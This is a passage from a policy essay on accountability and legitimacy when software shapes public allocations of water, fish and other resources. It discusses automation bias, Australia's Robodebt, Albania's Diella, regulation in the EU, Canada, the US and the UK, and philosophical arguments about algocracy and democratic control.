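| Vendor | The code | The agency accepted the product |
| Operator | When to run the software and what to enter | They followed the manual |
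| Signing official | Whether to accept the result | They had no means of checking it |

All six excuses can be true at once. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. The problem is worse when a vendor supplies the software and even the agency can't see how it works. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged performance scores that a private company calculated with secret software. The district used the scores in dismissal decisions without checking them. A federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, and the district later settled.

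Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person closest to an automated system tends to take the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. In an irrigation department, that would be the official who signs the release order.

### What a signature is worth

Many governments rely on the official who signs off on the system's recommendations as their main safeguard. The evidence suggests that this sign-off is effective only if the official has other information and enough time to use it.

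*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to 45 per cent. An official who sees only a number for each canal has less chance of noticing an error than these trained specialists, who had the scans in front of them.

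People don't necessarily trust software more than they trust other people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a personnel decision after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were not detectably more likely to follow the prediction when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert, but this doesn't show that they resisted bad advice.

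Outside the laboratory, how people respond to software's recommendations varies with their working conditions. From 2014, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. This could be because the software was usually right, but the clerks also lacked time and worried about how their supervisors would react.

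Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a fault produced some wrong risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They could compare the scores with the caller's allegations and the family's records.

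Checking each of a hundred canals for ten minutes would take an official more than 16 hours. More realistically, the software could pick out the few figures that differ most from last year's or from a simpler calculation. The agency could also insert some wrong figures and see how many the official catches before any water moves. Airport security services test their screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If officials miss most of the planted errors, the agency should treat the software as setting the shares, regardless of the official's formal role.

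### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare. According to Jones in *Fearful and forceless*, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people.

The Robodebt software used no machine learning. Welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals, so the software divided a year's income by 26. Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight, and the person would seem to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. Government staff had previously investigated such differences, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. A water agency could make the same mistake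 by dividing a farm's yearly meter reading by 52 and concluding that the farmer had pumped during a four-week ban.

Several people responsible for catching such errors caught this one. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled from 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the point, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level. Each successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but left the software running. The government did not concede that averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case.

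In her July 2023 report, the royal commissioner Catherine Holmes, a former judge, called the Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. She also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) maintains that a later investigation cleared him of this.

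The new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, because it was "unlikely it would obtain significant new evidence", as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports. A former High Court judge, appointed in December 2024 to reconsider the matter, decided that the public interest required an investigation, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The investigation's hearings were private.

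In March 2026, NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled social services officers who were preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. NACC referred neither Withnell nor Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient (*Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report*, 2026).

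SBS reports that the Federal Court approved an A$1.8 billion settlement for the victims in 2021, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, and that the government agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. But it took more than four years to stop the scheme and nearly eleven to establish who had misled whom, which is too long for a farmer who needs water this summer.

Australia still lacks the general legal framework for automated decisions that Holmes recommended. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), public consultation on a framework ended in January 2025, but the government hasn't said when it will publish a draft. The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill in September 2026, which would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and let people ask for a review. Tin Tức also describes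 a tool now used to set home-care support for older people. The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, found that it often underestimates their needs, yet staff aren't allowed to correct the result and so can't act as a safeguard, however well trained they are.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a chatbot from the government's online services portal, as Albania's minister for artificial intelligence. Reuters (2025) reported that Diella would "manage and award all public tenders". Rama said this would make the tenders free of corruption.

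Diella hasn't publicly awarded a tender. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, February 2026) reported that Diella was still a chatbot. In September, the head of the procurement agency said that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). By mid-November, Diella was handling about 20,000 interactions a day on the services portal, according to a government video in which the avatar gave the figure, covered in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

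The plan has also become more modest. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes AI that would analyse risk, prepare documents and keep a file on each business. Rama has announced a second system, Gjoni, for certain procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him promising that the process will be "manually auditable". This would be a real improvement on the original idea if losing bidders could also get a wrong award reversed.

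Prosecutors accuse officials at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group. ABC Color reports no sign that anybody used Diella for this. But the case shows why software alone can't remove corruption from an allocation. Even if a program works as intended, whoever controls it can still choose its criteria or change its data.

Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella, the virtual minister. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court regards Diella as a platform with no legal personality, and therefore not a minister. Using technology can't create, extend or transfer a public power, and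 responsibility stays with the body or official to whom the law gives that power.

So Rama answers for setting up and running the system, and the official with the legal power to award a tender would answer for the award. The court didn't name that official, and ABC Color reports that the government hasn't named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions either. The general principle may carry limited weight, because the court dismissed the case without deciding its merits. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that one judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone beyond what the parties asked. Two others dissented, arguing that a minister must be a human who can bear political and legal responsibility.

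### What current rules require

Several governments have general rules for AI or automated decisions. They wrote these rules mostly with welfare claimants, job applicants and dangerous machinery in mind, so the rules fit water or fishing allocation poorly.

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and two entries in its list of such systems seem relevant. The first covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of water. The Act's preamble gives monitoring water pressure as an example, so this entry is about keeping infrastructure safe and doesn't naturally cover software that divides water between users. The second covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether individuals are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. It might cover help with a household's water bill, but it probably doesn't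 cover an irrigation right and almost certainly doesn't cover a commercial fishing quota.

Even the water systems on the list are exempt from some important duties. A public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses most high-risk systems, but the Act exempts the infrastructure entry from this duty and from the right to an explanation. A utility could therefore have to test the software that protects its pipes without having to assess whose rights the software affects.

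An optimiser may not count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce outputs. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude some software that speeds up established optimisation methods, such as a system that allocates bandwidth on a communications satellite. The district's linear program probably wouldn't meet the definition. A quota policy trained by reinforcement learning probably would, but it probably wouldn't be on the high-risk list.

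The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

EU data protection law may help some people sooner, though it does not protect companies or rivers. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the rule might still cover an irrigation share set by software, even if an official routinely signs it off.

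Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making fits much better. It covers any technology that assists or replaces a federal official's judgement in an administrative decision, including software with fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether an optimiser counts as AI. Departments must publish an impact assessment that rates each system on a four-level scale by its effects, including those on people's rights, their economic interests and the sustainability of ecosystems. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also tell people how to challenge the decision.

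The federal fisheries department would have to follow the directive if it used software to decide who gets a fishing licence. It is less clear whether the directive covers a catch limit for a whole stock, because that isn't a decision about a particular person. Provinces manage most of Canada's water and public timber, and the directive doesn't bind them.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) covers federal agencies but not state water boards. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, among other things, access to critical government resources, critical infrastructure or public safety. Agencies must then test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer a way to appeal. A federal system that proposed irrigation shares could qualify if officials usually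 adopted its proposals. But each agency decides whether its own system qualifies, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The Bureau of Reclamation's work on the Colorado River probably isn't subject to these requirements, since the bureau mostly ran conventional simulations and officials chose the plan.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and many of their agencies, to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. It should apply to software that helps the Environment Agency decide who may take water from English rivers. But it only requires disclosure, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted just 33 published records in January 2025, about a year after the standard became mandatory for departments.

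| System | EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Canada | US federal guidance | UK standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agency's software proposes farms' water shares | Probably not | Yes, if federal | Only if a principal basis | Probably |
| National agency's software calculates the catch limit for a fish stock | No | Unclear | Only if a principal basis | Probably |
| State, provincial or local board divides a river | Probably not | No | No | No |
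| Software keeps a public water supply safe | Yes, from December 2027, but without a rights assessment | Only if it supports a federal decision about someone's rights or interests | Probably, if federal | Only if it affects decisions about the public |

Even where these rules apply, none of them requires a legislature to approve the objective function.

### What an agency could add

An agency can start by making one named senior person responsible for the system's objective. That person would answer for the formula, and the signing official would answer for checking the day's figures it produces. Canada's directive already makes a senior official in each programme responsible for compliance. Naming someone takes little effort, but that person also needs the authority to change the weights and switch the system off, or they will only take the blame for problems they cannot fix.

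The legislature could approve the weights. In Australia, either house of parliament can reject an amendment to the Murray–Darling Basin Plan. In February 2018 the Senate rejected one that would have cut the northern basin's target for recovering water for the environment from 390 to 320 gigalitres a year. New South Wales and Victoria threatened to leave the plan. The cut passed a few months later, after the government and the opposition agreed on other measures. This kind of approval is slow and invites bargaining, but here elected politicians did the bargaining and the number was public. Legislators would find it easier to vote on complete allocations for a normal year and a drought than on a list of weights.

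Governments have already agreed to set the catch of one valuable fish by formula. In 2011 the members of the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna, including Australia and Japan, adopted a rule that calculates the total catch for three years at a time from survey data and catch rates. The members chose the rule's goal themselves, which was a 70 per cent chance of rebuilding the breeding stock to 20 per cent of its unfished level by 2035. They also limited each change in the total catch to 3,000 tonnes. Scientists estimated the stock at about 5 per cent of its unfished level when the rule began and about 20 per cent by 2020. The rule was not the only cause of this recovery, because the members had already cut catches in 2009.

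The tuna rule also has a fallback. Every year scientists check whether new data lie outside the conditions they simulated, and if so, the members can depart from the formula by following steps they agreed on beforehand. Agreeing on the rule took a long time. Work began around 2002, and the members shelved an earlier formula after evidence emerged that real catches had been far higher than reported. They also still negotiate each country's share of the total, which is the most divisive question.

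Independent audits can find problems that an agency has missed or is reluctant to discuss. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms, and only three met all its basic requirements. A more useful example for natural resources is the New South Wales Natural Resources Commission, which reviews the state's water-sharing plans. In 2019 it found that the rules for the Barwon–Darling River had allowed so much pumping at low flows that drought conditions began three years early downstream. Irrigators disputed this, but the state tightened the rules the next year.

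The body being audited shouldn't decide whether the audit applies to it. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some hiring software, but lets them judge whether their software is covered. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18.

An appeal body has to be able to change the shares, which is difficult when one user's gain is another's loss. Houston's school district told its teachers that correcting one person's score would mean rerunning the analysis for everybody, which would be costly and could change other teachers' scores. One solution is to keep some shares in reserve. US law requires an appeals process for the first allocation of individual fishing quotas, and when regulators introduced them for red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico in 2007, they held back 3 per cent of the shares to settle disputes. The water district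 could similarly hold back 2 of the farms' 50 units until midsummer. A farmer who proved that the software had the wrong acreage could then get water immediately, without anyone else losing a share already promised. However, other farms would wait longer for those 2 units, and some may not be able to use them so late in the season.

Appeal rulings should also lead to changes in the software, which Carney's rulings on Robodebt never did. An agency could be required to suspend a calculation, or defend it publicly, as soon as an appeal body finds a fault that affects people besides the appellant.

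Monitoring should cover things the objective leaves out, such as the water level in household wells if the software maximises crop revenue. A federal programme has tracked fish, sandbars and other resources below Glen Canyon Dam since 1997, for roughly $10 million a year. A small irrigation district couldn't afford that, but it could measure a few dozen wells twice a year.

Expiry dates on allocation rules force somebody to review the results and decide again. The Colorado River rules of 2007 expired in 2026, and water-sharing plans in New South Wales normally last ten years. But an expiry date also gives power to whoever benefits from the rule that applies if there is no new agreement. If seniority replaces equal sharing in a drought, a senior district gets 60 units instead of 35, so it benefits from blocking a new agreement. A safer fallback would extend the old formula one season at a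 time while the legislature decides, with a fixed reserve for the river and household wells.

The agency also needs a fallback in case the software fails or a court suspends it. A short rule that staff can apply by hand, such as last year's shares reduced in proportion to this year's supply, would be less efficient but keep water moving. Staff should practise using it for a few days each year so that they still know how to run the canals without the software after their more experienced colleagues retire.

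## Arguments for and against letting an optimiser shape public allocations

Some people would object to letting an optimiser shape the allocation at all, even if the agency named a responsible official, held back water for appeals and practised running its canals by hand. Others would say that an agency with a better tool ought to use it. The two sides disagree about what makes a public decision legitimate, most of all when a system works well but few people understand it or had any say in it.

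### Better results

The instrumental argument judges a system by what it does for people:

1. Governments allocate water, fish and land in order to serve the people who depend on them.
2. If one system serves those people better than any feasible alternative, its decisions are legitimate.
3. In some places, a system built around an optimiser serves them better.
4. So in those places its decisions are legitimate.

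One difficulty is that whether an allocation is better depends on the goal. In the example of the two grain districts, the largest total harvest and equal harvests required very different allocations. An optimiser can find the allocation with the largest total, but it is better only to people who wanted the largest total. A defender can reply that some improvements don't depend on the choice of goal. If better timing of reservoir releases saves 5 units of water that used to spill, every user can have at least as much as before. But somebody still has to decide how to divide the 5 units, and on a river with many competing users, most gains come at another user's expense.

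The third premise also needs evidence from real rivers and fisheries, but there is little. The good results for the learned walleye quotas and the New Zealand reserves come only from simulations. On total walleye catch, a rule with three numbers did as well as a neural network, and "any feasible alternative" includes such simple rules.

The political philosopher David Estlund rejects the second premise, arguing that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. The legal scholar Danaher adds in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that if only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly as long as this made its verdicts more accurate. But he also thinks that a respectful process can't justify a decision that clearly leads to bad consequences, so he counts both process and results. This seems right for water, since a fair hearing does little for a village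 whose wells run dry.

### A share in the decision

According to the procedural argument, good results can't replace participation:

1. An allocation binds people who can't easily avoid it and who disagree about what it should achieve.
2. Those people are political equals, so nobody may settle the disagreement for the others without giving them a share in the decision.
3. Whoever writes an optimiser's objective settles part of the disagreement.
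4. So the people whom the allocation binds must have a share in choosing the objective.

The economist Kasy (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about AI in general in *The Political Economy of AI*. An AI system maximises a single measurable objective, while people have many conflicting ones, so its actions almost always create winners and losers. Judging the system for society as a whole means weighing some people's gains against others' losses. Kasy concludes that the public needs democratic control of the system's objectives and of the data and computers needed to pursue them. The people most affected by the decisions should have a particular say, at many levels of society and not only in national elections.

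Kasy gives two reasons. The first, a strategic one, is that people who control an objective tend to use it for their own ends. Kasy has profit-making companies in mind, so this applies less directly to a public water agency, though the agency may buy its software from such a company or want to avoid a fight with its largest irrigators. The second is that self-government is valuable in itself, which applies even to an agency that has no interests of its own and makes no mistakes.

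The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) that democratic participation is burdensome. He would have democratic institutions make the broad decisions, such as which standards a system must meet, and leave detailed ones, such as which data to train it on, to experts. An irrigation district could not hold a vote on every canal, but a detailed choice can affect as much water as a broad one. On Australia's Macquarie River, a rule about when to count expected inflows changed the long-term volume available by up to 22 per cent. An agency could meet both concerns by putting the choices that affect the most water to the public, even when they seem technical.

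Participation also does little to protect a minority that loses every vote. Most defenders of the procedural argument accept that some rights, such as a tribe's reserved water, should not be put to a vote.

### Reasons that each person could accept

The public-reason argument asks whether an agency could justify its decision to everyone, including people who took no part in it:

1. If an institution shapes people's lives deeply and they can't opt out, it must be justifiable to each of them on terms they can accept, despite their different beliefs.
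2. Some allocations of natural resources shape lives that deeply.
3. An optimiser that shapes such an allocation is part of the institution.
4. So the agency must be able to justify the optimiser's objective, and its use, on those terms.

*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) develops this argument from the work of John Rawls. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would hold in it. He also required the grounds of public institutions to withstand public scrutiny. Gabriel infers that an organisation's private goals can't justify using AI in such institutions, and that the organisation must test the system beforehand and explain its performance in non-technical language. Gabriel's examples are bail, welfare and credit, so the second premise needs checking for each natural resource. It clearly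 holds for a village's drinking water and probably holds for a farm's irrigation supply, but it probably doesn't hold for a hunting tag.

Reuben Binns argues in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) that the reasons an organisation gives must also cover the assumptions built into its software. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that members of the political community must be able to work out whether officials are using their power legitimately. On this view, an agency that cuts a farmer's water owes an explanation to city residents too, even if their supply did not change.

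However, too many objectives pass the test. An official could defend equal water for the two grain districts, equal harvests or a high total harvest with reasons that people on every side would recognise as fair to raise. Gabriel also applies Rawls's principle that inequalities must work to the greatest advantage of the worst-off, which would narrow the choice. But people disagree about that principle too, and Rawls meant it for a society's main institutions taken together, not for each reservoir.

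Public reason is still useful for excluding bad grounds for choosing weights. An agency couldn't defend its weights by saying that they came with the software or pleased a powerful grower. But it would need a vote, a panel or a legislature to choose among the remaining objectives, so in practice the argument from public reason depends on the procedural one.

Some people's reasons are also hard to express in terms that everyone accepts. A tribe may hold that a river is sacred, but an irrigator who doesn't share that belief can't be expected to accept it as a reason for losing water. A law can sometimes provide shared terms. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personality, which people can respect without holding any particular belief about the river.

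### The threat of algocracy

Danaher's main worry is about systems that produce good results. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He models the argument on Estlund's worry about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
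3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher points out that this problem differs from secrecy about personal data and can arise gradually. A government adopts a system because it is fast and accurate, then adds more complex ones, until nobody can follow how they reach their results. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the computer. An official who receives iWASAM's canal figures is in a similar position if she knows what the calculation is for but can't tell why one canal's figure fell overnight.

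Danaher rejects the reply that knowing the purpose is enough, because he thinks people whom the state can coerce should be able to examine the factors behind a decision, though not every line of code. A more promising reply is that governments can choose systems that people understand. He accepts this in principle but sees three obstacles: laws that protect trade secrets and government methods, machine learning that even its programmers can't fully interpret, and the habit of building new programs on top of old ones.

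These obstacles are more serious for some systems than for others. An angler can read the three-number walleye rule. Anybody with the data can rerun a linear program, but records for FORPLAN, which was a linear program, were so poor on several forests that later analysts couldn't reproduce its critical results. So the second premise is true of some allocation systems and not others, and agencies have a good deal of control over which kind they get.

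The first premise may be too demanding. Even before computers, few citizens understood how officials allocated water, and the public relied on experts to check the decisions. Danaher replies that this reliance was a compromise rather than an ideal, and that large-scale data analysis may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. He also thinks human review may only replace algocracy with rule by the few people able to do the reviewing. He has similar doubts about giving each citizen a personal AI assistant to explain official systems, because citizens would then depend on whoever built the assistant.

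Dependence on experts is less worrying when the experts work for different sides. In the Dutch nitrogen case, the court wanted the AERIUS model to be open enough for an expert hired by the volunteers to examine, and an independent foundation advised the judges. The volunteers didn't need to understand AERIUS fully, as long as somebody they trusted could check it and the court would listen.

Danaher accepts that these systems can be more accurate than officials, and he takes seriously Tal Zarsky's argument that careful automation could reduce officials' unconscious bias. He doesn't call for governments to abandon the systems, but he doubts that any single safeguard would be enough, and his conclusion is somewhat pessimistic.

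### Agencies, markets and seniority

Supporters of optimisers often answer all these objections with a comparison:

1. Expert agencies, markets and seniority rules also contain value judgements that few people chose.
2. Most people nevertheless treat these arrangements as legitimate.
3. An optimiser's objective is explicit, so people can inspect its value judgements more easily.
4. So an optimiser is at least as legitimate.

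The first premise is true, and Kasy's "welfare weights" give a way to demonstrate it. A welfare weight is the amount by which one person's gain counts in judging whether society is better off. The overall effect of a small change in policy is the sum, over everybody, of:

weight × change in that person's welfare

Kasy points out that the calculation also works in reverse, because any policy implies a set of weights that would justify it. Suppose the next unit of water would add 1 to a senior farmer's welfare and 4 to a junior farmer's. A seniority rule that gives it to the senior farmer produces the higher weighted total only if each unit of his welfare counts more than four times as much as the junior farmer's. A market would give the water to whoever paid more, much like an analysis that adds up everyone's euros. Kasy notes that an extra euro for a billionaire then counts the same as one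 for a starving person.

Kasy treats these implied weights as a measure of whose interests the powerful represent. That can be unfair to defenders of seniority, who may care about keeping promises or letting farmers plan ahead. His framework also excludes the libertarian view that an outcome is just if it results from property, contracts and voluntary exchange, regardless of its effect on welfare. The weights still show how much a rule harms the people who lose by it, whatever its supporters' motives.

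An explicit objective makes such costs easier to find, but it can also make matters worse. If a hundred officials each estimate how much water a crop needs, some will guess too high and others too low, whereas a wrong number in the software affects every field of that crop in the same way. Software also makes only the exceptions that somebody wrote into it, while an official can make one for a family in trouble, though also for a friend. A published formula may also look like a complete account of an agency's values, even though many of them are built into the baselines and the data.

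Explicit numbers can also make agreement harder, because ranchers and hikers who both supported a vague forestry law then have something definite to fight over. Such a dispute may be healthy in a legislature, but it is less healthy a week before planting.

The second premise leaves out some of the reasons people accept the older rules. A statute or a court usually backs them, farmers have planned around them for decades, and a farmer who loses water knows whom to sue. New software has none of these advantages at first. If the values in both the older rules and the software are hidden, comparing the two shows at most which is less bad.

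On balance, writing the objective down probably helps if people can see what it implies and a public body can change it. But an agency could get some of this benefit without letting an optimiser shape allocations, by calculating the weights its present rules imply, publishing them and asking the legislature whether it agrees with them.

### A proposal for explainable regulation

*AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) argues that AI could make regulation more legitimate. Its criticisms of current regulation are that regulators seldom revisit old rules, that the public can't find out the reasons for them, and that well-funded groups have more influence than poor ones. People who therefore see the rules as illegitimate are less likely to obey them. The criticism about secrecy is a little too sweeping, since the US government published its analysis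 of the Colorado River plans and took public comments on it. The criticism fits Australia's poorly documented water-management rules much better.

Hofweber and colleagues propose a system in which a separate software model represents the preferences of each group with a stake in the decision. The models learn these preferences from people's input, perhaps through a phone app. The system combines the preferences by an explicit rule, chosen to reflect a particular value such as fairness, and recommends a decision within the law. If the facts or the public's values change, it can recalculate and notify the regulator that an old decision no longer follows from them. The regulator makes the final decision and might have to publish reasons for departing from the recommendation. Hofweber and colleagues reject the simpler option of asking one large language model, because the reasons it gives may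 not be the ones that produced its answer.

The choice of voting rule can decide whether a government puts polluting power plants all in one neighbourhood or spreads them across several. Suppose there are five plants and five neighbourhoods of 100 people each. In a majority vote, the 400 people who would escape the plants can put all five next to the other 100. The alternative is to weight each vote by how much the person stands to lose. If each nearby plant does a person one unit of harm, concentrating the plants would harm each of the 100 by 4 units more and each of the 400 by 1 unit less, so the two sides tie at 400. If five plants together do ten times as much harm as one, the 100 win by 900 to 400. The weighted vote is fairer, but it protects the 100 only if whoever estimates the harm decides that five plants together do more than five times the harm of one.

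Under this proposal, anyone could see which rule the system used and argue for another. But people would still have to decide which groups to model, how to measure harm and which value to pursue. The combining step would be easy to explain, but the models of people's preferences might not be.

Requiring regulators to give reasons only when they depart from a recommendation could also encourage them to accept every recommendation. The Polish clerks who could change the software's classification of unemployed people almost never did. Requiring reasons for every decision would avoid this. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built such a system for regulation, so claims about its effects on legitimacy and compliance are predictions.

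### What people accept

In a study published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested how people react to the use of AI in setting the EU budget. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel each read one of three descriptions of how the EU divided its money, in which politicians decided alone, an AI system decided alone, or politicians approved the AI system's proposals. Participants rated the process on five-point scales. The table shows how far each average fell below the rating for politicians alone.

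| What participants rated | AI decides alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence on the decision | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Fairness of the process | 0.35 lower | No detectable difference |
| Likelihood of achieving the EU's goals | 0.22 lower | No detectable difference |
| Acceptance of the decision | 0.35 lower | No detectable difference |

Participants were less willing to accept the budget allocation when AI alone had made it, even though all three groups saw the same chart. But AI alone still scored 3.15 out of 5 for achieving the EU's goals, so *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, goes too far in saying that people consistently saw fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. Politicians also scored poorly on citizens' influence, averaging only 1.90. The descriptions promised optimal results without saying what the AI would count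 as optimal, so the experiment can't show how people would react to an objective they had read or helped to choose.

A later experiment is closer to natural resources. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. Quotas matched the sample to the population by age, gender and education. The sites were proposed by a citizens' council in one version and an AI system in the other, and a regional authority made the final decision in both. The AI system used technical and geographical data and information on local acceptance. Participants thought the council gave citizens slightly more influence, but their ratings of the fairness of the process and its results showed no detectable difference. Presenting energy supply as a matter of national security did not significantly change the comparison.

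Real deliberation had a surprisingly small advantage, perhaps because participants barely noticed the contrast. They rated the role of technology at about 3.6 out of 5 in the AI version and 3.2 in the other. The two versions also differed in how citizens took part, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The participants represented Germany as a whole, not people living next to a proposed site. In an earlier survey that Lünich and colleagues cite, half of Germans accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35 per cent accepted one within 500 metres of their home.

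People's reactions also depend on what they learn about a system. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a UK survey experiment that gave participants descriptions of AI use in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but left people feeling that they had less control. Both trust and perceived control fell sharply when a description stressed that officials couldn't assess the system, that the government couldn't easily stop relying on it, or that people couldn't challenge its decisions. A human office with the same faults would probably lose trust too. But an agency that advertises only efficiency may win support that disappears once people learn about the system's faults.

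How people experience losing a decision also matters. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a display shows them alongside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their preferences. Exploring the display increased their trust, their understanding of other people's views and their sense that the decision was legitimate. A drought agency could use a similar system to let irrigators hear from villagers whose wells had failed.

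The same display could also make people more willing to accept an unjust decision, so acceptance can't prove that a decision is legitimate. People may accept a system because they like its results, trust the government or don't know its faults. The 2025 review describes research in which general information about AI ethics had little effect on people's trust. Their existing attitudes to AI, privacy and government were better predictors of it.

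People may object to an allocation simply because they lost out or dislike AI, so their objection doesn't prove that the allocation is unfair. But it is a good reason to investigate. If irrigators object to a system after seeing its objective, results and known errors, they may have noticed something its designers missed.

### What each argument would require

Each argument demands more of an automatic system than of an advisory one, because nobody reviews the individual case before the automatic system acts.

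| Argument | Advisory system | Automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Officials make better decisions with its advice than without it | It does better than officials who have its advice, including in droughts, and any serious errors can be put right |
| Procedural | The people affected help choose the objective, and the deciding official answers to an elected body | They or their representatives have also approved the exact rule and can suspend or change it |
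| Public reason | The official can justify each decision without simply citing the model | The agency has justified the rule and its likely effects in advance, since no official gives reasons in each case |
| Algocracy | The official, and outsiders who challenge her, understand the main factors well enough to reject a figure | The people affected can follow how the rule works and take part in revising it, which excludes opaque systems even if they perform better |

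The arguments conflict most sharply when officials override a good system and make its decisions worse. The instrumental argument then supports removing the officials. This could be acceptable under the procedural argument if the public had agreed to it, but not under Danaher's argument if people could not understand the system that replaced the officials.

A small automatic system can meet these conditions more easily than a large advisory one. Suppose the farmers along a ditch agree on the water level at which their gates close automatically. They understand the rule, can see the level and can change it at their next meeting, and if a field dries out, they know which number to change. An advisory system that gives an official a hundred unexplained canal figures to sign every morning meets fewer of the conditions, even though a person makes every decision.
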